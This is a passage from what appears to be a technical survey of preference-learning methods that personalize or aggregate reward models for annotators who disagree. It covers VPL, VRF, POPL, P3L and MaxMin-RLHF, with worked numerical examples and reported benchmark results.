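2. Retrain each type's policy with DPO, weighting every annotator's labels by those probabilities.

Suppose an annotator has made three choices. The policy for one annotator type gives these choices probabilities of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.9, which multiply to 0.504. The policy for another type gives them 0.4, 0.5 and 0.3, which multiply to 0.06. If the two types are equally common, the probability that the annotator belongs to the first is 0.504 / (0.504 + 0.06), or about 89%. The next round of training weights the annotator's labels by 89% when updating the first policy and by 11% when updating the second.

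*MiCRo* also assumes a fixed number of reward functions, but doesn't require information about which labels came from the same person. It trains several scoring heads on top of a frozen reward model, and a router that sets each head's weight based on the prompt. The predicted choice is the weighted average of the heads' predictions. An extra term in the loss favours even weights, to keep one head from dominating.

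The router then learns from a small set of comparisons with stated contexts, 50 for each quality in the tests. For each comparison, it multiplies each head's weight by a factor that is larger the better the head predicted the choice. At the simplest setting, this factor is the probability the head gave the chosen response. If two heads start with equal weights and give the chosen response 90% and 30%, their new weights are 0.75 and 0.25. The router learns to produce such weights from the prompt and context, so a new user has to state a context but doesn't have to label anything.

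On the Reasonable Preference Reversal data, the routed mixture reached an average accuracy of 82.2%, compared with 78.4% for a mixture with fixed weights and 65.9% for a single reward. On HelpSteer2, the corresponding figures were 78.3%, 76.0% and 76.3%. When the heads were learned from a large general collection of comparisons, the advantage on the reversal data was much smaller, with 81.1% for the routed mixture and 80.0% for the single reward. The contexts were explicit and partly synthetic, so these tests don't show how well the router would work if it had to infer from a conversation what a user wanted.

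A mixture of a few types is a poor fit for people who fall between them. Suppose Cara gives detail and warmth equal weight, and the first response in a pair has 5 more points for detail and 3 fewer for warmth. Her score gap is 1, so she picks the first response 73% of the time, while Anna picks it 97% of the time and Ben 20%. A mixture that contains only Anna's and Ben's types, and gives them equal probability for Cara, predicts 58%. It needs a third type to predict her choices accurately, and more types for other people in between.

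### Weighted sums of shared features

A weighted-sum model can represent Cara with the same two features. Each person's reward is the sum of shared feature scores, each multiplied by that person's weight for the feature. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (Lee, Kweon and colleagues, 2026) combines this structure with an encoder like VPL's. Its features are outputs of a neural network, so they have no names and need not match clear qualities like detail or warmth.

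Variational reward factorization (VRF) turns each comparison in a user's history into a bell curve, then multiplies these curves together to get a single curve for the user. Narrower curves get more weight in the product. For example, if one curve has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, and another has a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 0.5, the combined curve has a mean of 2.6 and a standard deviation of 0.45. Each feature also has a bell curve in the same space, and a feature gets more weight the closer its curve is to the user's. A user with few labels can therefore benefit from patterns the model learned from other people.

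VRF also makes cautious predictions during training when the features that matter to a user favour different responses, and these predictions can be too cautious. In Anna's choice between A and B, detail favours A by 5 and warmth favours B by 5. With her true weights, VRF's formula gives a 75% chance that she picks A, but she picks A 95% of the time. The formula underestimates this because it treats her settled mixture of tastes as uncertainty about which taste applies.

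Lee and colleagues tested VRF with a 0.6-billion-parameter model on the simulated users of PersonalLLM and on two datasets of human choices, TL;DR (summaries) and PRISM. LoRe is an earlier weighted-sum method. The figures average accuracy for people in the training data and for new ones:

| Method | PersonalLLM, most diverse users | TL;DR, 150 labels per training user | PRISM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry | 90.4% | 60.9% | 60.1% |
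| VPL | 86.6% | 57.7% | 59.2% |
| LoRe | 89.0% | 61.7% | 60.0% |
| VRF | 95.3% | 62.9% | 61.8% |

VPL did worse than a single score on all three datasets. This is stronger evidence against VPL than the SPL experiments, because two of the datasets contain real people's choices. VRF did better than a single score on all three, but by only about 2 points on the two with real choices. As with written profiles, most of what a small model could predict about real choices did not depend on knowing the person.

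### Learning from examples in the prompt

A transformer can sometimes learn a new task from examples in its input, without any change to its parameters. In *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, Sun, Xu and Wei (2026) ask whether a reward model could learn a new person's preferences this way. The input contains the person's labelled pairs and an unlabelled pair, and the model predicts the missing label. They assume that rewards are weighted sums of known features.

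Their theorem shows that the predictions can remain wrong for some people even with unlimited training data and unlimited examples from each person. They analyse a single layer of simplified attention. It averages the feature differences between the two responses in each example, with the sign set by which response the person chose, then applies one fixed linear transformation to estimate the person's weights. But the average is not proportional to the weights, because strengthening an already strong preference hardly changes the person's choices.

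Suppose two features differ between the responses by +1 or −1, independently and with equal probability. A person with weights of 0.4 and 0.1 produces averages in a ratio of about 4 to 1, which matches the ratio of the weights. If the weights are 4 and 1, the ratio of the averages is about 23 to 1, because the first feature decides nearly every choice. No single linear transformation can correct both cases.

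Sun and colleagues conclude that even expressive transformers cannot adapt to unseen people from binary labels, which is more than this proof shows. If a person follows the Bradley–Terry model and labels enough varied pairs, ordinary logistic regression recovers their weights, so the labels contain the information and a deeper network might extract it. To address the problem, the researchers add the person's response times. They report large improvements on synthetic data and on human decisions, though response times for chatbot answers have the complications described earlier.

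The methods differ mainly in what they assume and in what they ask of a new user:

| Method | Assumption about preferences | Training labels | A new user provides |
|---|---|---|---|
| VPL and SPL | A short vector can summarize a person's tastes | Several from each annotator | Some labelled pairs |
| Mixture version of DPO | Each person belongs to one of a few types | Several from each annotator | Some labelled pairs |
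| *MiCRo* | The prompt and context determine how to mix a few rewards | Unlinked, plus a few with stated contexts | A context |
| VRF | Each person weights the same features differently | Several from each annotator | Some labelled pairs |
| In-context adaptation | Each person weights the same known features differently | Several from each annotator | Labelled pairs, perhaps with response times |

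### How different the training users must be

A model can't learn to serve tastes that nobody in its training data reveals. For weighted sums, we can say exactly how much variety in the data is enough.

Suppose that everyone in the training data has Anna's weights, and that the developer has enough labels to know their score gaps perfectly. The gap between A and B is 3, and so is the gap between C and D. Ben would pick B from the first pair and C from the second, but nothing in the data distinguishes the two pairs, and adding more people like Anna would not change that.

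One training user with Ben's weights is enough to solve the problem. If D and W are the differences in detail and warmth between A and B, the two users' gaps give

0.8 × D + 0.2 × W = 3

0.2 × D + 0.8 × W = −3

and the only solution is D = 5 and W = −5. The developer can now work out the gap for any other mixture of the two features, including Cara's.

With K features, training data from K users is sufficient if their weights are linearly independent, meaning that no user's weights are a combination of the others'. Any new user's gaps are then a combination of those K users' gaps. If the system has to serve every possible set of weights, K such users are also necessary, because otherwise some difference between features never affects a training label. The new user must also label pairs that reveal their weights. No number of choices like C against D would distinguish Anna from Ben.

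The convergence theorem of Sun and colleagues assumes a version of the same condition, namely that the averages summarizing the training users cover every direction in the feature space.

With limited data, the users' weights also have to differ by a reasonable amount. To find D − W, the developer divides the difference between Anna's and Ben's gaps by 0.6. If one user's weights were 0.51 and 0.49 and the other's were 0.49 and 0.51, the divisor would be 0.02, and any error in the measured difference would be multiplied by 50 in the estimate of D − W.

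The benefit of inferring the user also depends on how much users differ. In tests by Lee and colleagues, VRF beat Bradley–Terry on PersonalLLM by 4.9 points when users were most diverse, 4.0 when they were moderately diverse and 1.9 when they were nearly alike.

### Annotators who use the scale differently

Annotators with the same preferences can still use a rating scale differently. For example, a strict annotator might rate three responses 40, 50 and 60 out of 100, while a generous one rates them 60, 80 and 100. They agree about the order, but if their ratings are pooled, the strict annotator's favourite and the generous annotator's least favourite count as equally good.

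Per-annotator calibration corrects this by estimating each person's average and spread. Subtracting the averages (50 and 80) and dividing by the gaps between successive ratings (10 and 20) turns both sets into −1, 0 and 1. When one person compares two responses, that person's average cancels out, but their spread still matters if they also say how much better one response is. The reliability parameter described earlier makes a similar adjustment for ordinary choices.

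An average of a few ratings is unreliable, so it makes sense to pull it towards the average of all annotators. Suppose the overall average is 60, annotators' true averages vary around it with a standard deviation of 10, and each person's ratings vary around their own true average with a standard deviation of 20. If a new annotator's first three ratings average 80, the best estimate of their true average is about 69. After 50 ratings with the same average, the estimate is about 79.

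Calibration needs less data than a latent user variable because it estimates only one or two numbers per person. For the same reason, it can't represent two people who rank the responses in opposite orders. It can also remove real differences. An annotator who gives low ratings may have received worse responses than other annotators did, which random assignment would prevent. Or they may believe most responses are harmful, in which case subtracting their average discards their opinion.

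### Few labels, new users and changing tasks

Apart from the router in *MiCRo*, all the methods that infer a user need to know which labels came from the same person. A random tag for each annotator is enough, but many datasets don't include one. (Pareto-optimal preference learning tries to find groups without such tags.)

They also need several labels per person, and the number depends on how different the candidates are. One choice was enough to tell Anna from Ben because their score gaps for A and B were 3 and −3. If the gaps were 0.5 and −0.5, the system would need six more choices that fit Anna than fit Ben to be equally sure. When Kim and Kim gave SPL only two to four pairs per user instead of up to eight, its accuracy with four qualities and the smaller model fell from 61.6% to 58.1%, just over one percentage point above Bradley–Terry. Real users may not supply many more pairs, since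 people in PRISM averaged 5.7 conversations.

New users are harder to serve than those in the training data. On the most diverse version of PersonalLLM, a weighted-sum method called PReF reached 94.4% for training users and 81.1% for new ones. VRF almost closed this gap, with 95.6% and 95.1%. But the new users came from the same simulated population as the training users. A user whose taste is absent from the training data may get a z or a set of weights that fits someone else.

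Poddar and colleagues suggest that a wide distribution over z could indicate that the system has too little information about the user, and that the system could then decline to answer. They also point out that a personalized model could adapt to a user with harmful aims. A confident estimate of what the user wants would not prevent this.

Most of these methods also assume that one summary fits a person in every situation. Suppose Anna wants detail when she asks about work but warmth when she asks about a breakup, so that her weights reverse. If her history contains equal numbers of both kinds of question, the best single summary gives detail and warmth equal weight, as Cara's does. It predicts that Anna is indifferent between A and B, even though she firmly prefers one of them each time.

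The router in *MiCRo* can change its weights with the prompt, but it doesn't learn from Anna's choices. Lee and colleagues leave it to future work to make the weights adapt to both the user and the request. Such a model would need several of Anna's choices for each kind of task, but most users provide barely enough choices for one summary.

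## Pareto-optimal learning: a set of rewards from unlabelled groups

Most methods that infer a user's preferences need training data that shows which labels came from the same person. In *Pareto-Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context*, Boldi, Ding and colleagues (2024) propose Pareto-optimal preference learning (POPL), which doesn't need this information. POPL returns a set of reward functions or policies instead of a single one, and aims to include one that suits each group of annotators. The system then uses a few labels from a new user to choose a member of the set.

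The name comes from optimization with several objectives, where one candidate dominates another if it does at least as well on every objective and better on at least one. A candidate is Pareto-optimal, or non-dominated, if no other candidate dominates it. POPL treats each label as a separate objective. A reward function passes a label if it gives the preferred option the higher score, and a policy passes if it gives the preferred option the higher probability. A reward function that suits a minority can fail most labels and still be non-dominated, as long as every reward function that passes more labels fails some of the minority's labels.

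### The search

POPL looks for such candidates by trial and error:

1. Create a population of random candidates.
2. Put the labels in random order and go through them one at a time. At each label, discard the candidates that fail it. If all the remaining candidates fail, skip the label.
3. Stop when one candidate remains, or pick one at random if several are left after the last label. Copy it into the next population.
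4. Go back to the full population, reshuffle the labels and repeat steps 2 and 3 until the next population is full.
5. Add a little Gaussian noise to each candidate's parameters, so that some of the copies become better than the originals.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 for a fixed number of generations.

Steps 2 and 3 are called lexicase selection, a technique from genetic programming, where the objectives are usually tests that an evolving program has to pass. Because the order is random, a different label can come first each time. If the first label comes from a minority, the candidates that contradict it drop out immediately. Later labels that no remaining candidate matches have no effect, while compatible ones continue to narrow the set.

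Boldi and colleagues keep most of the network frozen and vary only its last layer, so each candidate reward is a list of weights on features that the network has already learned. Because a candidate is much smaller than a whole network, the search takes less than an hour on one A100 graphics processor for a reward model with 7 billion parameters. But if the frozen features don't capture something that a group cares about, no set of weights can express that group's preferences. The researchers also name as a limitation that the search doesn't use gradients, which would show how to change the weights to improve a candidate.

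Once the set exists, a new user's labels can identify a suitable reward in it, such as the one that agrees with the most labels. If the set contains 100 clearly different rewards, singling one out takes at least seven labels, even if each label rules out half of the remaining rewards.

### Four labels and three candidates

Suppose an app plans days out, and its annotators compare attractions. Art lovers prefer both the museum and the gallery to the stadium, while sports fans prefer the stadium to both. One person from each group labels each pair, which gives four labels:

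- Label 1: museum over stadium
- Label 2: gallery over stadium
- Label 3: stadium over gallery
- Label 4: stadium over museum

The population contains three candidate rewards:

| Candidate | Scores | Labels passed |
|---|---|---|
| A | Museum and gallery above stadium | 1 and 2 |
| B | Stadium above museum and gallery | 3 and 4 |
| C | Museum above stadium, stadium above gallery | 1 and 3 |

All three candidates pass half the labels, so they tie on average accuracy. Lexicase selection treats them differently. If label 2 comes first, only A passes, and if label 4 comes first, only B passes. If label 1 comes first, A and C remain. The next label that separates them is equally likely to be label 2, which A passes, or label 3, which C passes. In the same way, B and C have equal chances if label 3 comes first. The overall probabilities are therefore:

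- A: 1/4 + 1/4 × 1/2 = 3/8
- B: 1/4 + 1/4 × 1/2 = 3/8
- C: 1/4 × 1/2 + 1/4 × 1/2 = 1/4

Calculating these probabilities exactly is NP-hard, so nobody knows an efficient method for large populations with many labels. *Probabilistic Lexicase Selection* (Ding, Pantridge and Spector, 2023) gives an approximation. For each label, the method divides the probability among the candidates that pass it, in proportion to how many labels each passes in total. It then averages over the labels. In this example, the result is exact. In tests on evolving computer programs, the method ran up to ten times as fast as ordinary lexicase selection.

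### What the theorem requires

To justify the search, Boldi and colleagues state a theorem that the best policy for each group is Pareto-optimal on the pooled labels of all groups if the labels contain no noise. But they use an unusual definition of Pareto-optimality, under which a candidate must pass some label that every other candidate fails. Candidate C, which passes labels 1 and 3, is Pareto-optimal in the ordinary sense, because A fails label 3 and B fails label 1. It doesn't meet the paper's definition, because A also passes label 1 and B also passes label 3. If the population also contained a candidate that passes only labels 2 and 4, A and B would not meet the definition either.

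The theorem compares each group's best policy with all possible policies, and it can't be true under this definition. Whenever a policy passes a label, a very slightly different policy also passes it, so no policy is the only one that passes.

The published proof uses ordinary dominance instead. According to the proof, another policy that did at least as well on every label would be the best one for the group, which contradicts the starting assumption. But that policy might do better only on labels from other groups. Suppose the art lovers had compared only the museum with the stadium, and the sports fans only the gallery with the stadium. The dataset would contain only labels 1 and 3. C passes both, while A and B pass one each. So C dominates the rewards of both groups, although nobody in the example has C's preferences.

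The theorem does hold with ordinary dominance if every group labels every pair and each group's best policy passes all of that group's labels. A policy that passes all of one group's labels must then fail every label that contradicts them, so no other policy can pass the same labels plus additional ones. But real datasets rarely have a label from every group for every pair. Boldi and colleagues expect regularization, which limits how flexible the candidates can be, to prevent one candidate from satisfying groups with incompatible preferences. The theorem doesn't cover this effect, which depends on the network and the data.

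The other assumption, noiseless labels, matters because one mistake can promote a bad candidate. Suppose an annotator accidentally picks the car park over the museum, and nobody else compares the two. Candidate E ranks the options as A does, except that it puts the car park first. It passes labels 1 and 2 as well as the mistaken one, so it dominates A, and lexicase selection will never choose A again. E also meets the paper's definition, because it is the only candidate that passes the mistaken label.

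More labels for the same pair reduce the damage. If 99 other annotators choose the museum over the car park, A is no longer dominated. E is still non-dominated, but in a choice between A and E, lexicase selection picks E only 1% of the time.

Boldi and colleagues also describe a softer rule for noisy data, in which a candidate's chance of passing a label depends on the probability it assigns to that choice. If A scores the museum 2 points above the car park, the Bradley–Terry formula gives A a 12% chance of passing the mistaken label. A could therefore survive, but E would pass much more often.

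### Compromises and small groups

Lexicase selection can miss good compromises with some kinds of objective. In *On the Robustness of Lexicase Selection to Contradictory Objectives*, Shahbandegan and Dolson (2024) give the example of a buyer who wants a car that is both good and cheap. Lexicase selection would offer only the most expensive car or the one of lowest quality, because a car in the middle is not the best on either objective. Ding and colleagues explain that, in general, it selects only non-dominated candidates with the top score on at least one objective.

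POPL partly avoids this problem because its objectives are individual labels. Suppose two groups contribute 100 labels each. One candidate passes all of the first group's labels and none of the second's, another does the reverse, and a compromise passes 80 from each group. The compromise has an 80% chance of passing the first label drawn, and then an 80% chance of beating the only other candidate that passed it. Lexicase selection therefore picks the compromise 64% of the time, but would never pick it if the objectives were the two groups' total scores.

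A small group is at greater risk. Shahbandegan and Dolson use a formula for the chance that a candidate survives G generations in a population of size S, if each selection picks it with probability p and the population doesn't otherwise change:

survival = (1 − (1 − p)^S)^G

In their language-model experiment, Boldi and colleagues used a population of 1,000 and ran the search for 100 generations. Under those settings, a candidate with a 1% chance of being picked in each selection has a 99.6% chance of surviving all 100 generations. If the chance of being picked is 0.5%, the chance of survival is 51%, and at 0.1% it is practically zero. These figures are only a guide, because the real search also changes the copies and may rediscover lost candidates.

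A candidate that depends on one wrong label among thousands will therefore usually die out, but so will a candidate that suits a group with equally few labels, and nothing in the pooled data distinguishes the two. A larger population makes both more likely to survive, while using only some of the labels at a time makes survival harder. Boldi and colleagues used batches of 64 labels in one experiment, and a group that supplied 1% of the data would be missing from about half of these.

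### Keeping one person's views together

A set of reward functions can represent which options appeal to the same people, but a separate spread for each option can't. Suppose art lovers and sports fans are equally numerous, and each attraction has a utility of 1 for the people who like it and 0 for the others. Even if distributional preference learning learned these utilities perfectly, it would describe each of the three attractions as worth 0 or 1 with equal probability. If the app then added up independent draws for a day with two stops, every combination would also look the same. But a day at the museum and gallery gives art lovers 2 and sports fans 0, while a day at the museum and stadium gives everyone 1.

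Rewards A and B show this difference because each adds up the day from a single point of view. Boldi and colleagues argue that the spreads are enough for a chatbot that gives a single response and only has to avoid risky ones. A policy that makes a series of decisions for the same person needs more than the spreads.

POPL doesn't learn that the people who prefer the museum to the stadium also prefer the gallery, because anonymous labels don't contain this information. Each candidate is coherent only because it is a single reward function, so C is as coherent as A. In the earlier example of two populations that split evenly on every pair of three responses, POPL would receive the same labels from both. All six rankings would be non-dominated, although one population contains only two of them.

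The set may therefore include the groups' real preferences without showing which members are real or how many people share them. Boldi and colleagues assume only that a large enough set will have at least one member that matches each group. This may be enough for personalization, since the user's own labels can rule out the other members. It is less suitable for fairness between groups, because a rule that protects the worst-off member of the set might protect a group that doesn't exist.

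### Experiments with simulated groups

Boldi and colleagues first used the artificial test from distributional preference learning, in which a hidden coin flip determines the value of every option above 0.8. They compared POPL with Bayesian reward extrapolation (B-REx), which also produces a large set of rewards. B-REx draws rewards at random, with a higher chance of drawing those that make the pooled labels more probable under the Bradley–Terry model. To choose a reward for each group, they used labels from that group equal in number to 2% of the training data.

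POPL's set contained a reward that matched each group well. B-REx's contained a good match only for the group that valued the high options. The reward it chose for the other group did not reflect that group's preference for every option below 0.8 over every option above it. The researchers attribute this to the Bradley–Terry assumption, which they say made B-REx concentrate on one group. This fits B-REx's purpose of measuring uncertainty about a single shared reward.

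In the next test, a grid world, an agent had to reach a goal quickly through one of two doors. One simulated group preferred the top door and the other the bottom door. Here POPL learned policies directly. The baseline fine-tuned the last layer of 500 policies on the pooled labels with contrastive preference learning, a method that, like DPO, needs no separate reward model. Both methods had about the same computing time. POPL found policies for both doors, while the baseline found none for one of the groups. All 500 baseline policies had the same training objective, so training many of them added little variety.

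A larger test used Meta-World, a benchmark of simulated robot-arm tasks. One group wanted the robot to finish quickly and the other wanted it to move its joints slowly for safety, though each also gave the other's aim a little weight. Over ten runs, the best POPL policy for each group tended to score higher than the baseline's. POPL also found better compromises between speed and safety, as expected when each label is a separate objective.

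These experiments show that the search can recover groups without tags, but the conditions were favourable. Each experiment had two simulated groups that clearly differed, and programs generated the labels from each group's known reward or ideal policy.

### The language-model test

The last experiment used Anthropic's mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons, and the jailbreak test described earlier. Boldi and colleagues started with a LLaMA-2-7B reward model that others had already trained on the data, and ran POPL on its last layer. They took 100 random rewards from the final population and scored each response by their average. For a more cautious score, they used the 10th percentile of the 100 rewards:

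| Method | Score | Jailbreak rate | Helpfulness accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard reward model | Single score | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| B-REx | Average | 28.3% | 67.5% |
| B-REx | 10th percentile | 27.8% | 50.4% |
| POPL | Average | 17.6% | 66.1% |
| POPL | 10th percentile | 15.0% | 65.7% |

The average score is the more interesting result, because distributional preference learning beat the standard model only with a low quantile. POPL scored the harmful response higher in 33 of the 187 test pairs, compared with 47 for the standard model, which is a fairly large difference for a small test. But POPL also lost about two points of helpfulness accuracy, so it may have just given more weight to harmlessness. A standard model trained only on harmlessness labels did far better than POPL on this test. Comparing POPL with a weighted combination of separate helpfulness and harmlessness rewards would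 show whether POPL offers a better trade-off.

The cautious scores are harder to compare. Categorical distributional preference learning reached 13.4% and the mean-and-variance version 20.3%, but both used the 0.01 quantile, which is far more cautious than the 10th percentile. Their quantile is also taken over the model's estimate of how utility varies with the hidden context, while POPL's is taken over the members of the set. A view's share of that set depends on how often the search selects it, not on how many people hold it. The gap between 15.0% and 13.4% is only three pairs.

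The experiment also didn't test whether POPL can personalize, which is its main purpose. It combined all 100 rewards into one score instead of using a few labels to choose a reward for someone who cares mostly about helpfulness or mostly about harmlessness. The evidence for personalization comes from the simulated tasks.

### P3L: shared directions instead of a set

Kalra, Novoseller and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback*, also train on anonymous labels, but they construct a new reward for each user instead of choosing from a fixed set. Their method, Preference-PCA Pluralistic Learning (P3L), is for simulated robots and vehicles, and its labels compare trajectories, which are sequences of states and actions. It has four steps:

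1. An encoder turns each trajectory into a vector. It learns to give similar vectors to two partly hidden copies of the same trajectory and different vectors to different trajectories, without using any preference labels.
2. For each label, the program subtracts the vector of the rejected trajectory from that of the preferred one. Principal component analysis (PCA) then finds a few perpendicular directions along which these differences vary most. P3L keeps both orientations of each direction, because one user may like what another dislikes.
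3. A new user compares some pairs of trajectories. P3L gives each direction a weight based on how well it predicts the user's choices, and adds up the weighted directions to get the user's reward.
4. Reinforcement learning trains a policy on that reward.

The third step weights each direction by the probability it gives to the user's choices, averaged on a log scale and divided by the total for all directions. Suppose "fast" gives the user's choices an average probability of 0.8 and its opposite, "slow", gives them 0.2, while "smooth" and its opposite, "jerky", both give them 0.5. Dividing by the total of 2 gives weights of 0.4, 0.1, 0.25 and 0.25. "Smooth" and "jerky" cancel out, leaving a reward of 0.3 for speed and nothing for smoothness.

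P3L assumes that a person's reward is approximately a weighted sum of a few shared directions, and a developer has to decide in advance how many to keep. If the assumption holds, P3L can serve someone whose preferences fall between those of two groups, whereas POPL can do so only if its set happens to include a reward that falls there.

The crowd's choices may contribute little to these directions. Reversing a label reverses the difference vector, which doesn't change the variation around zero. PCA normally measures variation around the average instead, so the labels affect the result only through the average difference vector. If two equally large groups always disagree, that average is close to zero. The directions then depend almost entirely on which trajectories the annotators compared, and most of the information about preferences has to come from the new user. Repeating the training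 with shuffled labels would show how much the crowd's choices add.

Kalra and colleagues compared P3L with a single reward model and with variational preference learning (VPL). They also tested a version of P3L whose encoder, like VPL's, uses the annotators' identities. The table shows how accurately each method predicted the choices of simulated users, averaged over five runs:

| Task | Single reward | VPL | P3L, anonymous | P3L, known annotators |
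|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway driving | 70.2% | 66.7% | 78.7% | 84.9% |
| Robot arm with four goals | 54.7% | 52.0% | 93.5% | 93.0% |
| Humanoid robot | 76.3% | 74.9% | 77.9% | 88.3% |
| Kitchen robot, two tasks | 50.0% | 50.4% | 90.4% | 100% |
| Kitchen robot, four tasks | 55.3% | 51.7% | 72.2% | 78.4% |

The anonymous version beat both baselines on every task, though only slightly for the humanoid robot. It also predicted the choices of users whose goals were absent from the training data. For the robot arm, its accuracy for these users was 94.3%, about the same as for familiar ones, while VPL's was 42.3%. One would expect this if the directions depend mainly on the trajectories and not on the crowd's preferences. P3L also trains much faster. For the humanoid robot, the anonymous version took 14 seconds and VPL took about five hours.

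Better predictions didn't always lead to better behaviour. In the kitchen with four tasks, policies trained on the anonymous version's rewards completed the user's preferred task in only 4.6% of attempts, compared with 10.3% for VPL and 66.1% for P3L with known annotators. With two tasks, the figures were 33.4%, 36.3% and 83.4%. A reward can rank most recorded trajectories correctly and still be a poor guide for a policy that has to produce new ones. Knowing which annotator gave each label therefore improved behaviour in the kitchen much more than one would expect from the prediction accuracies.

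VPL is a weak baseline here because it predicted choices less accurately than a single reward on most of the tasks. Kalra and colleagues report that it suffered from posterior collapse. They did not compare P3L with POPL. Their simulated users also had simple preferences, each caring about one objective above all others.

The training labels for POPL and P3L can be anonymous, but both methods need labels known to come from the new user. In the main P3L experiments, each simulated user answered between 15 and 250 questions. For the robot arm, fewer answers gave similar accuracy, about 90%. The four-task kitchen used 180 answers per user, far more than most real users would be willing to give.

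## Choosing one policy for people who disagree

A developer who knows every group's reward function still needs a rule for combining the groups' interests when one system serves them all. A chatbot without accounts can't tell its users apart, and some decisions, such as which requests to refuse, are usually the same for everyone. According to *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, a training loss already works as a rule for combining interests, even if nobody intended it. In ordinary preference learning, that rule is roughly the Borda count, which ignores how strongly people feel.

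### Three rules, three answers

Suppose a cooking assistant serves experienced cooks, who make up 80% of its users, and beginners, who make up the other 20%. The developer can choose between brief recipes, brief recipes with the technical terms explained, and step-by-step lessons. The second and third columns show each group's utility:

| Policy | Experienced cooks (80%) | Beginners (20%) | Average utility | Lowest utility | Largest regret |
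|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brief | 10 | 0 | 8.0 | 0 | 4 |
| Explained | 8 | 2 | 6.8 | 2 | 2 |
| Step-by-step | 4 | 4 | 4.0 | 4 | 6 |

Maximizing expected utility, averaged over all users, selects the brief recipes. The max-min rule makes the worst-off group's utility as high as possible, so it selects the lessons. A group's regret is the utility it would get from its own best policy minus the utility it actually gets. Minimizing the largest regret selects the explained recipes, which give each group a regret of only 2. Chidambaram and colleagues use a mixture version of DPO to find annotator types, then apply this last rule to produce a single policy for all the types.

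Only expected utility depends on group size, so the other two rules would give the same answers even if beginners made up 1% of users. Those two rules give different answers from each other because beginners gain little from any policy. Max-min selects the lessons because they raise the beginners from 0 to 4, even though the experienced cooks lose 6 points, while the regret rule counts that loss against the lessons.

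All three rules need a common unit of utility. If the developer had measured the beginners' utilities in units a fifth of the size, the values would be 0, 10 and 20. Expected utility and max-min would then both favour the explained recipes, and the regret rule would favour the lessons. Unlike the other two rules, max-min also needs a common zero point. As explained earlier, comparisons never determine that point.

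A population-proportional rule avoids these comparisons between people. It gives each group influence over the system's behaviour in proportion to its size. In the simplest version, the system picks a user at random and does what that user likes best. The assistant would give brief recipes 80% of the time and lessons 20% of the time, so experienced cooks would get 8.8 on average and beginners 0.8. The developer needs to know only people's favourites, and nobody gains by lying about theirs. But the assistant would never give the explained recipes, a compromise that both groups rank second, because nobody ranks them first.

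### Training for the worst-off group

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, turned the max-min rule into a training method. It starts with several reward models and a dataset that shows which labels came from the same person:

1. Assign each annotator to the reward model that gives their choices the highest probability.
2. Refit each reward model to the labels of the annotators assigned to it. Repeat both steps until the groups settle.
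3. Calculate the average reward that the current policy gives each group.
4. Update the policy to raise the lowest of these averages, with the usual penalty for moving away from the reference model. Repeat steps 3 and 4.

As the policy improves for one group, another may become the worst off, and the next update will then optimize for that group instead. Step 3 compares averages from different reward models, so how the developer sets each model's zero point can determine which group counts as worst off.

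The researchers tested the method on Tulu2-7B, an open language model, with GPT-4 playing the annotators. They used three pairs of groups with different preferences. The steps that assign annotators and refit the reward models sorted everyone correctly after four rounds. GPT-4 then judged how often each trained model's answers beat those of the untrained one:

| Training | Pair 1 | Pair 2 | Pair 3 |
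|---|---|---|---|
| Max-min | 57.5% and 60.0% | 54.5% and 56.0% | 57.8% and 55.6% |
| Single reward, equal groups | 56.0% and 52.0% | 53.7% and 54.0% | 55.9% and 52.6% |
| Single reward, groups 10 to 1 | 55.1% and 45.1% | 54.0% and 46.0% | 56.0% and 45.0% |

The single reward predicted the smaller group's choices poorly. At a ratio of 10 to 1, it got only 42% of them right for the first pair, which is worse than guessing. But the max-min models apparently learned from equal numbers of users in each group, so the middle row is the fairer comparison. Their advantage in that row is mostly 1 to 3 points, which could easily be chance with 50 test prompts.

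The uneven case matters more in practice, and Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2026) argue in *SharedRep-RLHF* that max-min learning handles it poorly. They repeated a smaller experiment by Chakraborty and colleagues, in which the majority prefers positive film reviews and the minority prefers short ones. As the minority's share of the data fell, the max-min policy served the minority worse. The minority had to supply about 20% of the data before the policy served it nearly as well as the majority.

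The problem comes from the reward models rather than the max-min objective, because the method fits each group's model to that group's labels alone. A model's error is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the number of labels. If a minority supplies 200 labels out of 10,000, its reward model has about seven times the error of the majority's. Training then optimizes the policy for a poor estimate of what the minority wants.

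SharedRep-RLHF keeps the max-min objective but changes the reward models. All groups share a layer that reduces a response's features to a few traits, and each group has its own weights for these traits. Suppose a language model represents each response with 4,096 numbers and the shared layer reduces them to 8 traits. A minority's 200 labels then have to determine only 8 weights instead of 4,096, because the traits are learned from everyone's labels. Mukherjee and colleagues proved that, if rewards are weighted sums of known features, the error bound for their estimates shrinks as the whole dataset grows. In tests on film reviews, mathematical reasoning and dialogue, their method improved on MaxMin-RLHF's win rate by up to 20%.

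This works to the extent that the groups have something in common. If nobody in the majority cares about a trait, the developer can learn little about it from the majority's labels and has to rely on the minority's few labels. A minority with distinctive preferences therefore benefits least. The guarantee also requires the developer to know which group each annotator belongs to. Otherwise, the developer has to identify the groups first, which is harder when one of them is small.

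### How much average utility the labels can lose

Expected utility has the opposite problem, because the target is clear but comparisons can't identify it. Gölz and colleagues use distortion, the worst-case ratio introduced earlier, to measure how far a method can fall short of that target. At a distortion of 5, the learned policy may deliver only a fifth of the best achievable average utility.

Their analysis puts everyone's utilities between 0 and 1. Each user chooses according to a personal Bradley–Terry model with a temperature parameter s, picking a response with utility u over one with utility v with probability σ(s × (u − v)). Although s is called a temperature, a higher s means more decisive choices.

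In a worst case for s = 10, about 4.8% of users value one special response at 1 and all others at 0. The remaining 95.2% value the special response at 0 and every other response at 0.01. The minority almost always picks the special response, while the majority picks it about 47.5% of the time because the difference in value is so small. Overall, every pair of responses splits 50/50. The special response has five times the average utility of any other, but anonymous labels don't distinguish it, so any method will usually miss it when there are many responses to choose from.

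The earlier lower bound of 5 at s = 10 comes from cases like this, and it applies to any method if each user gives one label. Nash learning from human feedback achieves this bound. It works directly with the win rates instead of fitting a score to each response, and looks for a policy that no other policy can beat on average when users compare their responses. Formally, two players each choose a policy within a set distance of the reference model and try to win more of the comparisons. The solution is the Nash equilibrium of this game.

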